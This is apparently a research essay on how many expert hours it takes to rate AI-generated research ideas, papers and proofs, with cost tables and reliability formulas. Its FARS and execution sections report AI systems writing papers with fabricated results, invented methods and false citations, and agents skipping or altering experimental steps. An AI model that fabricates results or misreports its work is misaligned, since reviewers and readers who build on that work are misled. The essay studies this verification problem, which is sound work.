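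Checking novelty properly may need a separate task. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) asked experts to look for plagiarism in AI-generated proposals. It told them that they usually needed to read only the first four sections, and suggested putting a summary of the method into a literature search tool. This seems a more efficient way to check novelty than a general review, but the paper also told the experts to expect rephrased versions of existing research, which could lead to false accusations. To guard against this, the organizers planned to check the strongest cases with the original papers' authors.

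### The cost of rating and of execution

The 298 reviews in the first study covered 130 different ideas, because 17 ideas appeared in both AI groups. That is 2.3 reviews per idea, which makes it possible to compare the costs:

| Step | Reviews per idea | Expert hours per idea | Payment per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the proposal | 2.3 | 1.2 | $57 |
| Carrying out the idea | – | 102 | About $2,640, plus computing |
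| Reviewing the paper and code | 4.2 | 3.7 | $210 |

The payment for carrying out an idea is based on the study's rate of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and would be much higher at an ordinary academic wage.

Rating all 130 ideas took 157 hours, about 1% of the 6.6 working years it would have taken to carry them out. Because rating takes so little time by comparison, it is worth doing even if it is only slightly better than chance at identifying good ideas.

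It isn't clear that these ratings predicted how good the finished papers would be. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas the correlation was −0.32, so more exciting proposals tended to produce less exciting papers. In samples this small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The ratings could therefore have some predictive value that the study was too small to detect, especially since disagreement between reviewers weakens any correlation.

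### Nine minutes to choose between two ideas

A narrower question takes less time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 experts read pairs of ideas from published papers and judged which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. They took an average of 9.1 minutes per pair, including the time to write a reason. Individual experts' averages apparently ranged from 4.5 to 15 minutes. Each expert earned $50 for about nine pairs, or roughly $37 an hour.

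The majority vote of five experts was right for only 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about the same as tossing a coin. Adding more votes wouldn't help if the experts shared mistaken assumptions. The pairs came from a deliberately difficult set, and with so few of them, the experts' true accuracy could be above 60%.

Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, and compare this to agreement at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people guessing at random would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, only slightly less often than the experts did.

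A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of earlier papers got 64.4% of the same pairs right. On 35 of the projects from the execution study, which couldn't have been in its training data, its accuracy was 63.6%. A model like this could help choose which ideas to test, but 35 projects are too few to show how reliable it is.

### Ideas from newer models

Later studies give less detail about time. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare pairs of research plans, each up to 750 words long. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals. The reported total of 225 hours is exactly 300 comparisons at the allotted 45 minutes each, so it probably wasn't measured. The experts also had to check the marking criteria for each goal, which would make the task longer than a simple comparison.

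For each of 100 goals, three experts compared a plan from a newly trained model with one from the original version. They preferred the new model's plan 70% of the time. All three agreed on 33 of the goals. If each expert had had a 70% chance of choosing the new model's plan, whatever the goal, all three would have agreed on about 37. The comparisons are therefore good evidence of which model was better on average, but little evidence of which plan was better for a particular goal.

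The largest recent study is *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 blind comparisons of ideas from 24 AI systems, including the late-2025 models GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They chose the better idea on five criteria, or declared a tie or both ideas bad. They weren't allowed to look up other papers. They were paid, but the study doesn't report how long they took.

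The 6,000 comparisons would take 900 hours at nine minutes each, or 4,500 hours at 45 minutes each, which is more than a week of full-time work per researcher. The actual total seems closer to 900 hours, because the researchers didn't have to search the literature or write reasons for their choices.

Two researchers comparing the same pair of ideas agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, no better than in 2024. Even so, the ranking of the 24 systems hardly changed when Chen and colleagues randomly left out half of the researchers, because each system had taken part in hundreds of comparisons. Quick ratings can therefore be unreliable for a single idea but still rank AI systems consistently.

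Consistent ratings can still share a bias. Researchers preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time when the systems being compared were of similar strength. The longer proposals may have been better, but raters may also favor detail. Such a preference could have helped the AI ideas in the 2024 study, which were about 30% longer than the human ones.

No 2026 study appears to have timed experts rating ideas from newer models. The best estimate for a written rating with several scores is still half an hour, though newer models may write more convincing proposals that take longer to assess.

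### When an experiment costs less than a rating

Carrying out research ideas has become much cheaper since the Stanford studies. In 2024, Si and colleagues tried using an AI agent to do it, but the results were misleading because the agent often skipped or changed steps. By early 2026, the system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* could run over 90% of the ideas that Claude 4.5 models proposed for training language models from scratch.

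In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed small experiments and other agents implemented them in a median of 12 minutes. When a single AI researcher proposed the experiments, a set of five cost an average of $15.31, including rerunning each one. That is about $3 per experiment, roughly an eighth of what Stanford paid for one expert rating.

These experiments are far smaller than the 100-hour projects, and someone still has to decide whether they answer the right question and check the implementations. Auditors judged 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3% of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol. For ideas that an AI system can test this cheaply, it may make sense to run a small experiment first and have experts review the result instead of the proposal.

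## Reviewing complete papers written by AI

In a timed study, graduate students took an average of 96 minutes to review a machine-learning paper on their own, and 25 to 34 minutes when they had an AI system's report. Only eight of the 36 papers in the study were written by AI. A much larger set of reviews, covering 140 AI-written papers, has no record of how long the reviewing took. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof can save an expert most of the work of verifying a result, but the expert still has to judge whether the computer checked the right statement and whether the result matters.

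### 166 papers and 282 reviews

FARS, built by a team at the AI firm Analemma, does machine-learning research without human help while it runs. Its agents propose an idea, plan the experiments, run them and write the paper. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the first public run produced 166 papers in 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Each paper is short and tests a single hypothesis. Analemma kept the weak papers and the negative results in the collection.

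Finding people to review the papers was harder. An open call on social media drew 583 applications, from which Analemma selected 88 volunteers, mostly doctoral students. All had reviewed before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20 papers. Analemma asked each for roughly five to ten reviews, but only 55 submitted any. Those 55 wrote 282 valid reviews, about five each. If all 88 had written five, there would have been 440.

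As a result, 47 papers got three reviews, 48 got two, 45 got one and 26 got none. Reviewers picked their own papers, so the 26 unreviewed papers may have looked duller or harder to judge than the rest.

Tang and colleagues don't report how long the reviews took. If each of the 282 reviews took three hours, the earlier estimate for a conference review, the total would be about 850 hours, twice as long as FARS took to produce the papers. The true total could be lower because the papers are short, or much higher because the reviewers had to check code and logs as well as text. If each review took the 10 hours Ngiam logged for reviews of that kind, the total would be about 2,800 hours.

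### Checking papers against their own logs

Reviewers had the code, experiment logs and raw output for each paper. The review form required an integrity audit, in which they compared the paper's claims with these files and looked for eight kinds of problem. The instructions separated deception from ordinary weakness. For example, citing a paper that doesn't exist counted as a violation, but misspelling an author's name in a real reference didn't.

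Reviewers flagged violations in 47 of the 282 reviews, or 16.7%. Many more reviews, 44%, described at least one of the eight problems, often as a weakness rather than a violation. Tang and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reviewers' comments:

| Problem | Reviews that mention it | Of those, reviews that flagged a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or flawed experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory numbers or statements | 37 | 19 |
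| Vague or poorly reasoned writing | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods, or methods that don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| False citations | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

The audit finds problems that a reviewer reading only the paper would probably miss, such as a method that differs from the code. That reviewer could still spot contradictory numbers.

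The data don't support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that reviewers reliably find the gravest problems. Nobody planted errors in these papers, so the number that reviewers missed is unknown. Reviewers also rarely flagged the same paper. The 47 flags fell on 39 papers, so at most eight papers got more than one. If the flags had been scattered at random among the reviews, they would have fallen on about 42 papers, and if reviewers had agreed completely, on about 23. Some reviewers may have skipped the audit or done it quickly, and others may have seen the same problem but called it a weakness instead of flagging it. Either way, one clean audit is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

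Reviewers flagged 43.5% of the papers they rated 0, but only 2% of those they rated 6. They had seen the audit before giving their ratings, and finding a fabricated result presumably lowered the rating. These figures therefore don't show that auditors could save time by skipping papers that make a good first impression.

### Low scores and little agreement

Reviewers rated papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The mean score was 3.17, and no paper received an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviews. Reviewers mainly complained of thin evidence, and 93% of reviews criticized the experiments.

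Reviewers gave identical ratings to 28% of those 95 papers and differed by one step on 47%. The average gap between a paper's highest and lowest rating was 2.0 points, which Tang and colleagues consider normal for machine learning. But no one used the top of the scale, so large gaps were hardly possible. Shuffling the ratings among the papers would have produced an average gap of about 2.3 points. The reviewers therefore agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, and their ratings were about as noisy as those at ICLR.

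In 74.5% of the reviews, the reviewer disclosed using an AI model, mostly to polish the language or summarize. Even if someone had timed these reviews, most of the times would be for reviewers who had AI help.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI tool working alone, gave the FARS papers a mean score of 5.0, compared with 3.2 from people. But it rated only 1.8% of the papers at 6 or above, while people rated 11.4% that high. Its scores seem to cluster in the middle of the scale, which would make it less useful for picking out the best papers.

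### 96 minutes alone, 25 with a report

In the timed study, *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that extracts a paper's claims, checks them against the literature and the paper's derivations, and runs the code where it can. They recruited ten master's and doctoral students who had reviewed before. Three different students reviewed each of the 36 papers, one under each of three conditions. Review time was measured from opening the paper to submitting the review, excluding breaks.

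| | Alone | With a report from Codex, a coding agent | With a report from FactReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per paper | 95.6 minutes | 33.7 minutes | 24.8 minutes |
| Known problems found per paper | 5.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Known problems found per hour | 3.5 | 12.6 | 22.7 |

These times were measured, unlike nearly all the hours in earlier sections, which reviewers recalled from memory. Reviewing without help took about half the three hours estimated for a conference review, and close to the 109 minutes that untrained reviewers took in the *BMJ* trial. People may work faster in a study because no author's career depends on the result, or the surveys may overstate how long real reviews take.

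AI help saves a lot of time, but it may not do so by making checking faster. The 36 papers came from a set that averaged about 120 checkable claims each. A student who spent 25 minutes on such a paper had about 12 seconds per claim, so the students must have taken much of the report on trust. In a separate test, participants who examined FactReview's extra findings accepted 84.6% of them. A hurried reviewer might wrongly pass on the rest, about one in seven. The timed comparison measured the problems found and the time spent, but not false alarms.

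The list of known problems may also have favoured FactReview, because annotators built it by correcting and extending a list of claims that FactReview's software had extracted.

FactReview's AI models cost an average of $3.20 per paper, but running other people's code remains difficult. Of 28 papers with code, the system completed an experiment for 14 and got usable evidence for only eight. Papers like those from FARS, which come with logs and raw output, should be easier to check.

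AI-written papers may take longer to review because they contain more problems. In the larger collection used to test FactReview, 52 AI-written papers had 776 flawed or questionable claims, about 15 each, while 52 accepted ICLR papers had 430, about eight each. Neither number is typical, because the researchers deliberately sampled more papers that reviewers had criticized heavily. The average review times cover all 36 papers, so they can't show whether the eight AI-written ones took longer.

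None of these studies reports a separate review time for alignment or safety papers written by AI, including the 13 by FARS, which wrote more on this subject than on any other topic it chose for itself. An alignment paper that reports experiments may take about as long to review as other machine-learning papers. One that rests on a conceptual argument has no experiment logs to check it against, so the reviewer has to work through the reasoning.

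### Seven minutes per criticism

If AI systems write the first reviews, experts may spend their time judging criticisms instead of papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports how many hours this kind of work took, though for papers written by people. Forty-five scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance and then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

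The work took 469 hours. Of the 82 papers, 55 were judged by one scientist each and 27 by two, giving 109 expert reports. The second scientists rejudged 908 of the criticisms, which brought the total to 3,868 judgements.

| Unit | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 82 | 5.7 hours |
| One expert's report on a paper | 109 | 4.3 hours |
| Criticism | 2,960 | 9.5 minutes |
| One expert's judgement of a criticism | 3,868 | 7.3 minutes |

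The last row is the best guide to how long one expert needs, because the 9.5 minutes includes second opinions on almost a third of the criticisms. Each report covered about 35 criticisms, and the papers averaged 8,800 words. The time presumably includes reading the paper, so an expert who already knew it would need less.

The study's appendix gives a lower figure of about three hours per paper. At that rate, the 109 reports would take about 330 hours, or five minutes per judgement, instead of 469 hours. The lower figure may be a rough average for a typical paper, but the difference is too large to be explained by rounding. Five to seven minutes per judgement is a reasonable range.

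The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 36.2% for the worst. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 53.1% and 50.2%, not significantly different from the best human. However, between 82% and 86% of the models' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human.

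Part of GPT-5.2's lead may come from its instructions. The researchers told the AI reviewers to raise at most five points, all of them significant. Human reviewers had no limit and raised almost nine on average, including minor corrections that help authors but count against the reviewer on this measure. The limit probably raised the models' scores, although the researchers describe it as a stricter bar for AI.

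The models' most common fault was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce the analysis, although the collaboration keeps those details internal and doesn't expect authors to publish them. The models also reported information as missing when it was in the paper. Catching this mistake requires finding the passage, which is probably one reason a judgement takes minutes rather than seconds.

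The AI reviewers were good at tedious work, such as checking statistics and reading code. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had inspected the code, and said that doing so regularly "would consume a substantial amount of time". About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 82% of those were correct.

The researchers also tested whether AI could judge the criticisms in place of the experts. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with an expert about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two experts agreed with each other. But the experts marked about 88% of criticisms correct, so a judge who always answered "correct" would have done about as well. On significance, where the answers varied more, the model agreed with an expert 56.7% of the time, and two experts agreed 59.9% of the time. This result is more encouraging, though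 the low agreement between experts also shows how subjective the judgement is.

### What a checked proof saves

A one-symbol error can invalidate a mathematical paper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

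Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but one day is too short to find most errors. OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

A formal proof is written as code that a computer can check. The most popular software for this is Lean, introduced in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces repeated manual checking, since no mathematician can verify every result they rely on. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it, so it would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts, or roughly 325 papers, came with a formal proof. That leaves almost 400 for people to check in the usual way.

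When a computer has fully checked a proof, an expert doesn't have to read it to know that it is valid. The expert does have to compare the formal statement of the theorem, which is usually much shorter than the proof, with the claim in the paper, because the computer checks only what the code states. For example, if the code assumes two conditions that can never both hold, Lean will accept any conclusion drawn from them. The expert also has to check that the code proves the paper's main theorem rather than a minor step, and that it contains no unproved assumptions. Software can list the assumptions, but someone has to decide whether they are acceptable.

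The translation into code can itself introduce errors. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate program checks. Human mathematicians then write the explanation. They don't have to verify the proof, but they do have to understand it well enough to explain it to others.

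People can verify a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze still had small doubts about the proof of an important theorem, so he challenged others to formalize it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, though they didn't fully understand it. This established that the theorem was true, but a reviewer deciding how important a result is, or whether its method could solve other problems, may still need to follow the argument.

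Checking a proof doesn't show whether the result is new or whether its authors gave proper credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that all ten solutions came with Lean proofs and cost about $2,000 in total to produce. That is about $200 per solution, or roughly the cost of three hours of an American academic's time. The same article describes the Leiden Declaration, in which mathematicians warned that AI companies were bypassing peer review and threatening the integrity of attribution. An expert still has to search the literature for earlier work, which takes as long for a checked proof as for any other.

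Records of how long experts take to check AI-written proofs are hard to find, so any estimate of the time saved by formal verification is a guess. The one here assumes that a mathematician needs 16 hours to check an ordinary manuscript and four to judge one whose main result Lean has verified. Without any formal proofs, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 11,600 hours, or nearly six working years. With formal proofs for 325 of them, the total falls by a third to about 7,700 hours, more than 80% of it spent on the manuscripts without formal proofs. Under these assumptions, formalizing more manuscripts would save far more expert time than speeding up review of those Lean has already checked.

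## A worked estimate of the hours to rate one AI-produced artifact

An expert probably needs about half an hour to rate an AI-written research idea, three hours to rate a complete paper mainly from its text, and eight hours or more to check the code and data as well. Rating 1,000 artifacts with three experts each would take between 1,500 and 24,000 hours. Getting a score that would hardly change with different raters takes far longer, about 51 hours per paper.

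### The cases side by side

Two studies of AI work outside ordinary peer review extend the range. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI on professional tasks, experts ranked unlabelled work from their own occupations and took over an hour on average for each comparison. In *PaperBench* (2025), AI agents tried to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt.

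| Object judged | Depth of judgment | Hours | Basis | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a paper | Place in a ranking of ten | 0.1 | Assumed | Arbuzov and colleagues |
| Criticism of a paper | Whether it is correct, significant and supported | 0.1 | Reported total | *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* |
| Pair of research ideas | Choice of the better one, with a reason | 0.15 | Reported average | Wen and colleagues |
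| Machine-learning paper | Review with an AI report | 0.4 | Timed | Yue and colleagues |
| Research idea | Five scores with reasons | 0.5 | Self-reported | Si and colleagues |
| Telescope proposal | Score and comments | 0.7 | Self-reported | Kerzendorf and colleagues |
| Short paper with code | Scores and reasons | 0.9 | Self-reported | Si and colleagues |
| Professional work product | Ranking with detailed reasons | Over 1 | Reported average | *GDPval* |
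| Machine-learning paper | Review without help | 1.6 | Timed | Yue and colleagues |
| Conference paper | Full review | 3 | Self-reported | ISMIR |
| Journal manuscript | First review | 4 | Self-reported | LeBlanc and colleagues |
| Grant proposal | Full review | 5 | Self-reported | Pollitt and colleagues |
| Social science manuscript | Full review | 7.35 | Self-reported | Puehringer and colleagues |
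| Working paper, mostly in social science | Report and nine ratings | 8 | Self-reported | Reinstein |
| Psychology manuscript | Review with checks of data and code | 10 | Logged by one reviewer | Ngiam |
| Attempted replication of a paper | Every item on a long checklist | Tens | Rough estimate | *PaperBench* |

Some of these figures are medians and others are means, and most come from the raters' memory. AI wrote few of the complete papers.

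Review time seems to depend more on the depth of judgment than on the type of object. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that a reviewer can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract, a figure and knowledge of the field. To judge whether the paper's claims are valid, the reviewer has to trace each one through the evidence, methods and assumptions. Consistent with this, reviewers in the Discovery Stack pilot who judged only a paper's impact took half as long as those who also judged its quality.

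An artifact's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to rate. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, say that a brief AI answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, and that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days. They give no timings, but if they are right, any estimate in the table could be much too low for raters working outside their field.

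### Why a rating might take less time than a review

A rating doesn't need a report for the authors. The average journal report in Publons' data has 477 words, which would take about half an hour to write at an assumed 15 words a minute. Leaving out the report would shorten a four-hour review by only about an eighth, and it would make the rating harder to check, because a score without reasons could be a guess.

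Many AI-produced artifacts are also short. The researchers who reviewed short papers for Si and colleagues took less than an hour, even though they also had the code.

Raters can also save time by comparing artifacts in batches. ALMA, the radio observatory, has shown that this works on a large scale. According to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, more than 1,000 reviewers submitted nearly 15,000 ranks and comments on 1,497 proposals, or about ten per proposal. If each took 40 minutes, as in the European Southern Observatory's trial, a proposal used nearly seven hours of reviewing, more than two conference reviews at three hours each. Quick judgments therefore save expert time only if each artifact needs few of them.

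Comparisons aren't always quick, either. The GDPval experts needed over an hour, probably because they had to read reference files and write detailed justifications. Even then, two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

### Why it might take more

For the FARS papers, Tang and colleagues dropped reviewers' usual assumption that authors did the work they describe. FARS checks a paper's citations and traces its numbers back to the experiments before finishing it, yet reviewers still flagged false citations and fabricated results. Before submitting a few of the papers to a preprint server, the company had people recheck each one's facts, citations and consistency with its code and data.

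Good writing can also make errors in AI-written papers hard to see. Reviewers gave the FARS papers an average of 2.46 out of 4 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a study in which manuscripts written with AI help were less likely to be published the more sophisticated their writing was, while the opposite held for other manuscripts. Good prose may therefore mislead raters who take it as a sign of careful work.

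Some errors appear only in the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one scientist said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem that, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong. Another thought an AI criticism was correct but couldn't be sure without reading the rest of the code.

The PaperBench checklists show how long a thorough inspection can take. They average 416 requirements per paper, and the researchers broke these down until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, checking one attempt would take 104 hours. Checking it in 30 hours would allow about four minutes per requirement.

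A rater may not have to finish such an inspection if the paper is clearly bad, for example if they find a fatal flaw in the first 20 minutes. About half of the FARS reviews rated the paper 0 or 2 out of 10, and reviewers were more confident about low ratings than high ones. A pool with many weak papers might therefore take less time per paper than the table suggests, but no one has tested this by timing reviews of papers like these.

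There is good evidence that ideas and short proposals can be rated quickly, since they contain little to inspect. The case for a longer estimate is stronger for complete papers, because skipping the report saves minutes while checking the code can add hours. The 25-minute reviews that Yue and colleagues timed are the main evidence against this, but those reviewers probably relied heavily on an AI report.

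### Three budgets for 1,000 artifacts

Three ratings for each of 1,000 artifacts make 3,000 ratings. The wage cost below assumes $69.25 an hour, the American rate that Aczel and colleagues calculated.

| Hours per rating | Total hours | Working years | Wage-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.75 | $104,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 4.5 | $623,000 |
| 8 | 24,000 | 12 | $1.66 million |

The half-hour budget suits written ideas, and the three-hour budget suits papers judged from their text. The eight-hour budget matches the median time The Unjournal's evaluators spend, but they don't necessarily check code, so an integrity audit of a complicated project could take longer.

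Reviewers could save time by giving every artifact three half-hour ratings and then giving the 100 highest-rated artifacts three eight-hour reviews each. That would take 3,900 hours, or about two working years. But they might discard good work after the quick ratings, since ratings of ideas in the Stanford studies hardly predicted the finished papers' scores.

These budgets include only the raters' own hours, and recruiting could add many more. At the response rates for the FARS reviews, 3,000 ratings would require nearly 6,400 applicants, of whom about 960 would be selected and about 600 would submit ratings. Spending five minutes on each application would take about 530 hours, more than a third of the budget at half an hour per rating. Paid raters would probably drop out less often and do more ratings each, which would reduce the time spent on recruiting.

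Someone also has to write the instructions and check the results. Each PaperBench checklist took several weeks to prepare with one of the paper's authors. In the FARS study, reviewers filed three of the 284 reviews under the wrong paper. Computing costs less, at least for the papers that Yue and colleagues tested. When their system completed an experiment, the average cost was $14.40, the price of about 12 minutes of an expert's time.

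### How many raters a reliable score needs

Three raters may be too few, depending on how much they disagree. The reliability of an average score, *R*, is how strongly it would correlate with the average from a separate group of the same size. Averaging *n* ratings divides the review noise *v* by *n*, so:

*R* = 1 ÷ (1 + *v*/*n*)

Solving for the number of raters gives:

*n* = *vR* ÷ (1 − *R*)

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* puts the noise for ICLR 2027 at 4.21. At that level, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 4.21 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 16.8 reviews, or 17 in practice. At three hours per review, that would be 51 hours per paper, or about 25 working years for 1,000 papers.

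The table also shows the result for a noise of 2.45, which Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the 2014 NeurIPS experiment.

| Reliability | Reviews at noise 4.21 | Hours | Reviews at noise 2.45 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 51 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 114 | 23 | 69 |

A reliability of 0.8 is a demanding target. Three ICLR reviews reach only 0.42, but their average still correlates at 0.65 with the quality that reviewers collectively see in a paper. Using 17 reviews raises that correlation to 0.90, which is a useful gain but takes almost six times the work.

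The calculation assumes independent errors between raters, equal noise across papers and raters, and a fine enough rating scale. With ICLR's four-level scale, the number of reviews needed rises from 17 to 21.

The result also depends on how much the artifacts vary in quality. Noise is measured relative to that variation, so it falls when the artifacts differ more, even if raters disagree as much as before. A collection of AI papers that ranges from broken to excellent would need fewer raters than one where every paper is mediocre. The FARS ratings were about as noisy as ICLR's, which is some reason to expect a similar number of raters.

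ICLR's final ratings have much lower noise, between 1.1 and 1.7, which would put the estimate at only five to seven reviews. But reviewers settle on those ratings after reading each other's comments. If they move toward a colleague's mistaken view, they agree more without being more accurate.

A reliable average rating can still be wrong, even when the raters are independent. If 17 people read a paper and none opens the code, they can all miss the same fabricated result. The same 51 hours would cover six eight-hour reviews. If each of these were as noisy as a shorter review, their average would have a reliability of only 0.59, but the reviewers would be more likely to find the fabrication. For research that other people will build on, the six longer reviews seem the better choice.

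### Production cost against review cost

Three five-hour reviews at $69.25 an hour cost about $1,040. FARS spent about $1,120 per paper on computing and AI models, so reviewing one of its papers this way would cost almost as much as producing it, though the FARS figure appears to exclude the salaries of the people who built the system. The three reviews would cost $623 at three hours each and $1,662 at eight hours each. At Aczel and colleagues' hourly rate for China, three five-hour reviews would cost about $500.

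These prices also affect how many raters to use when the goal is to compare AI systems and not to score each paper. A fixed budget can pay for more papers or for more ratings of each paper. The most precise average comes from:

*n* = √(*v* × cost of an artifact ÷ cost of a rating)

For a $1,120 paper and a three-hour review costing $208, the formula gives about five raters per paper. Using three would cost only about 5% more for the same precision. For ideas that cost less than a dollar to generate, the formula gives less than one rater, so it is better to rate more ideas once each than to rate any idea twice.

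Failed attempts complicate the comparison. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI models had a budget of $300 for each of 68 open mathematical problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of up to $10,200 per solution including the failed attempts. Experts didn't have to read the failures because every solution had to pass formal verification, whereas someone has to read a FARS paper to find out that it failed.

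### Models of the checking bottleneck

Several papers from 2026 model what happens when production gets cheaper but checking doesn't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that more computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying the result. The paper predicts that people will use unverified work rather than slow down. For research, that would mean a growing share of AI-produced papers that no expert has rated.

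Achim's model goes further and predicts that making research easier to produce could reduce the total amount of verified knowledge. Researchers in the model know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is. The difficulty of producing broad projects used to discourage weak researchers from imitating strong ones. As production gets easier, the editor has to demand even broader projects to tell weak researchers from strong ones, and these projects take longer to review.

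Eventually it takes too much reviewing time to distinguish strong work from weak. More scrutiny then goes to weak work, so each hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so they then offer less time. Past a certain point, verified knowledge and reviewing time both stop growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

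In one version of the model, the chance of confirming a sound idea rises with review time, with diminishing returns, and falls as the project's scope grows. If three hours of review gives a 50% chance, six hours gives 75%. For a project with twice the scope, three hours gives 29%.

The prediction assumes that technology makes research easier to produce but not to review. The timings by Yue and colleagues are some evidence against that assumption. Achim also shows that better verification tools or more informative screening would increase verified knowledge and the supply of reviewing. A quick rating could therefore be worth more than the hours it saves, if it separates strong work from weak.

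Better AI may reduce checking time only slowly. In the model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the AI's error rate. If finding an existing error takes 30 minutes on average, each halving of the error rate saves 21 minutes, whether from 40% to 20% or from 10% to 5%. Once the AI is good enough, the best checking time is zero.

In the model, a reviewer who overestimates the AI's reliability by a factor of four finishes sooner, but the missed errors outweigh the time saved, for a net loss equivalent to 48 minutes. Measuring only review speed would make this look like an improvement.

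### Moving the checking to machines

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between producing and verifying work nearly vanishes when a computer can check the work exactly, while experts still have to judge whether other work is new and important. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which one researcher spent five weeks directing AI agents that built everything from application software to a processor design, with computer-checked proofs. No person reviewed the proofs, and the researcher focused on the designs and on what the proofs were supposed to show. The project logged more than 250 caught errors, and no incorrect proof got through.

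Most research can't be checked exactly, but a better format could still save raters time. Ma points out that every reader of an ordinary paper has to reconstruct its argument, so every rater repeats that work, whether there are three or 17. Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a map of which evidence and assumptions support each claim. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a format that software can check in stages, taking seconds for the structure, minutes for the argument, and hours or days to rerun the experiments. Experts would then judge only what the software can't. Neither proposal includes measurements of the expert time it would save.

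AI graders are already much cheaper than people for some of this work. The PaperBench grader cost about $66 per attempt, compared with about $2,100 for 30 hours of an expert's time. Using a model from early 2025, it agreed with human grades on 83% of requirements. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. These results suggest that AI could do most of the grading while experts check a sample, though agreement rates alone can't show whether the AI and the experts make the same mistakes.

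Whether such help is enough depends on how fast the number of artifacts grows. At the rate of its first run, FARS would produce nearly 3,500 papers in a year. Reviewing each one three times, at three hours per review, would take almost 16 working years. The 74% time saving that Yue and colleagues measured would cut that to about four, but the total would return to about 16 if the system's output roughly quadrupled.
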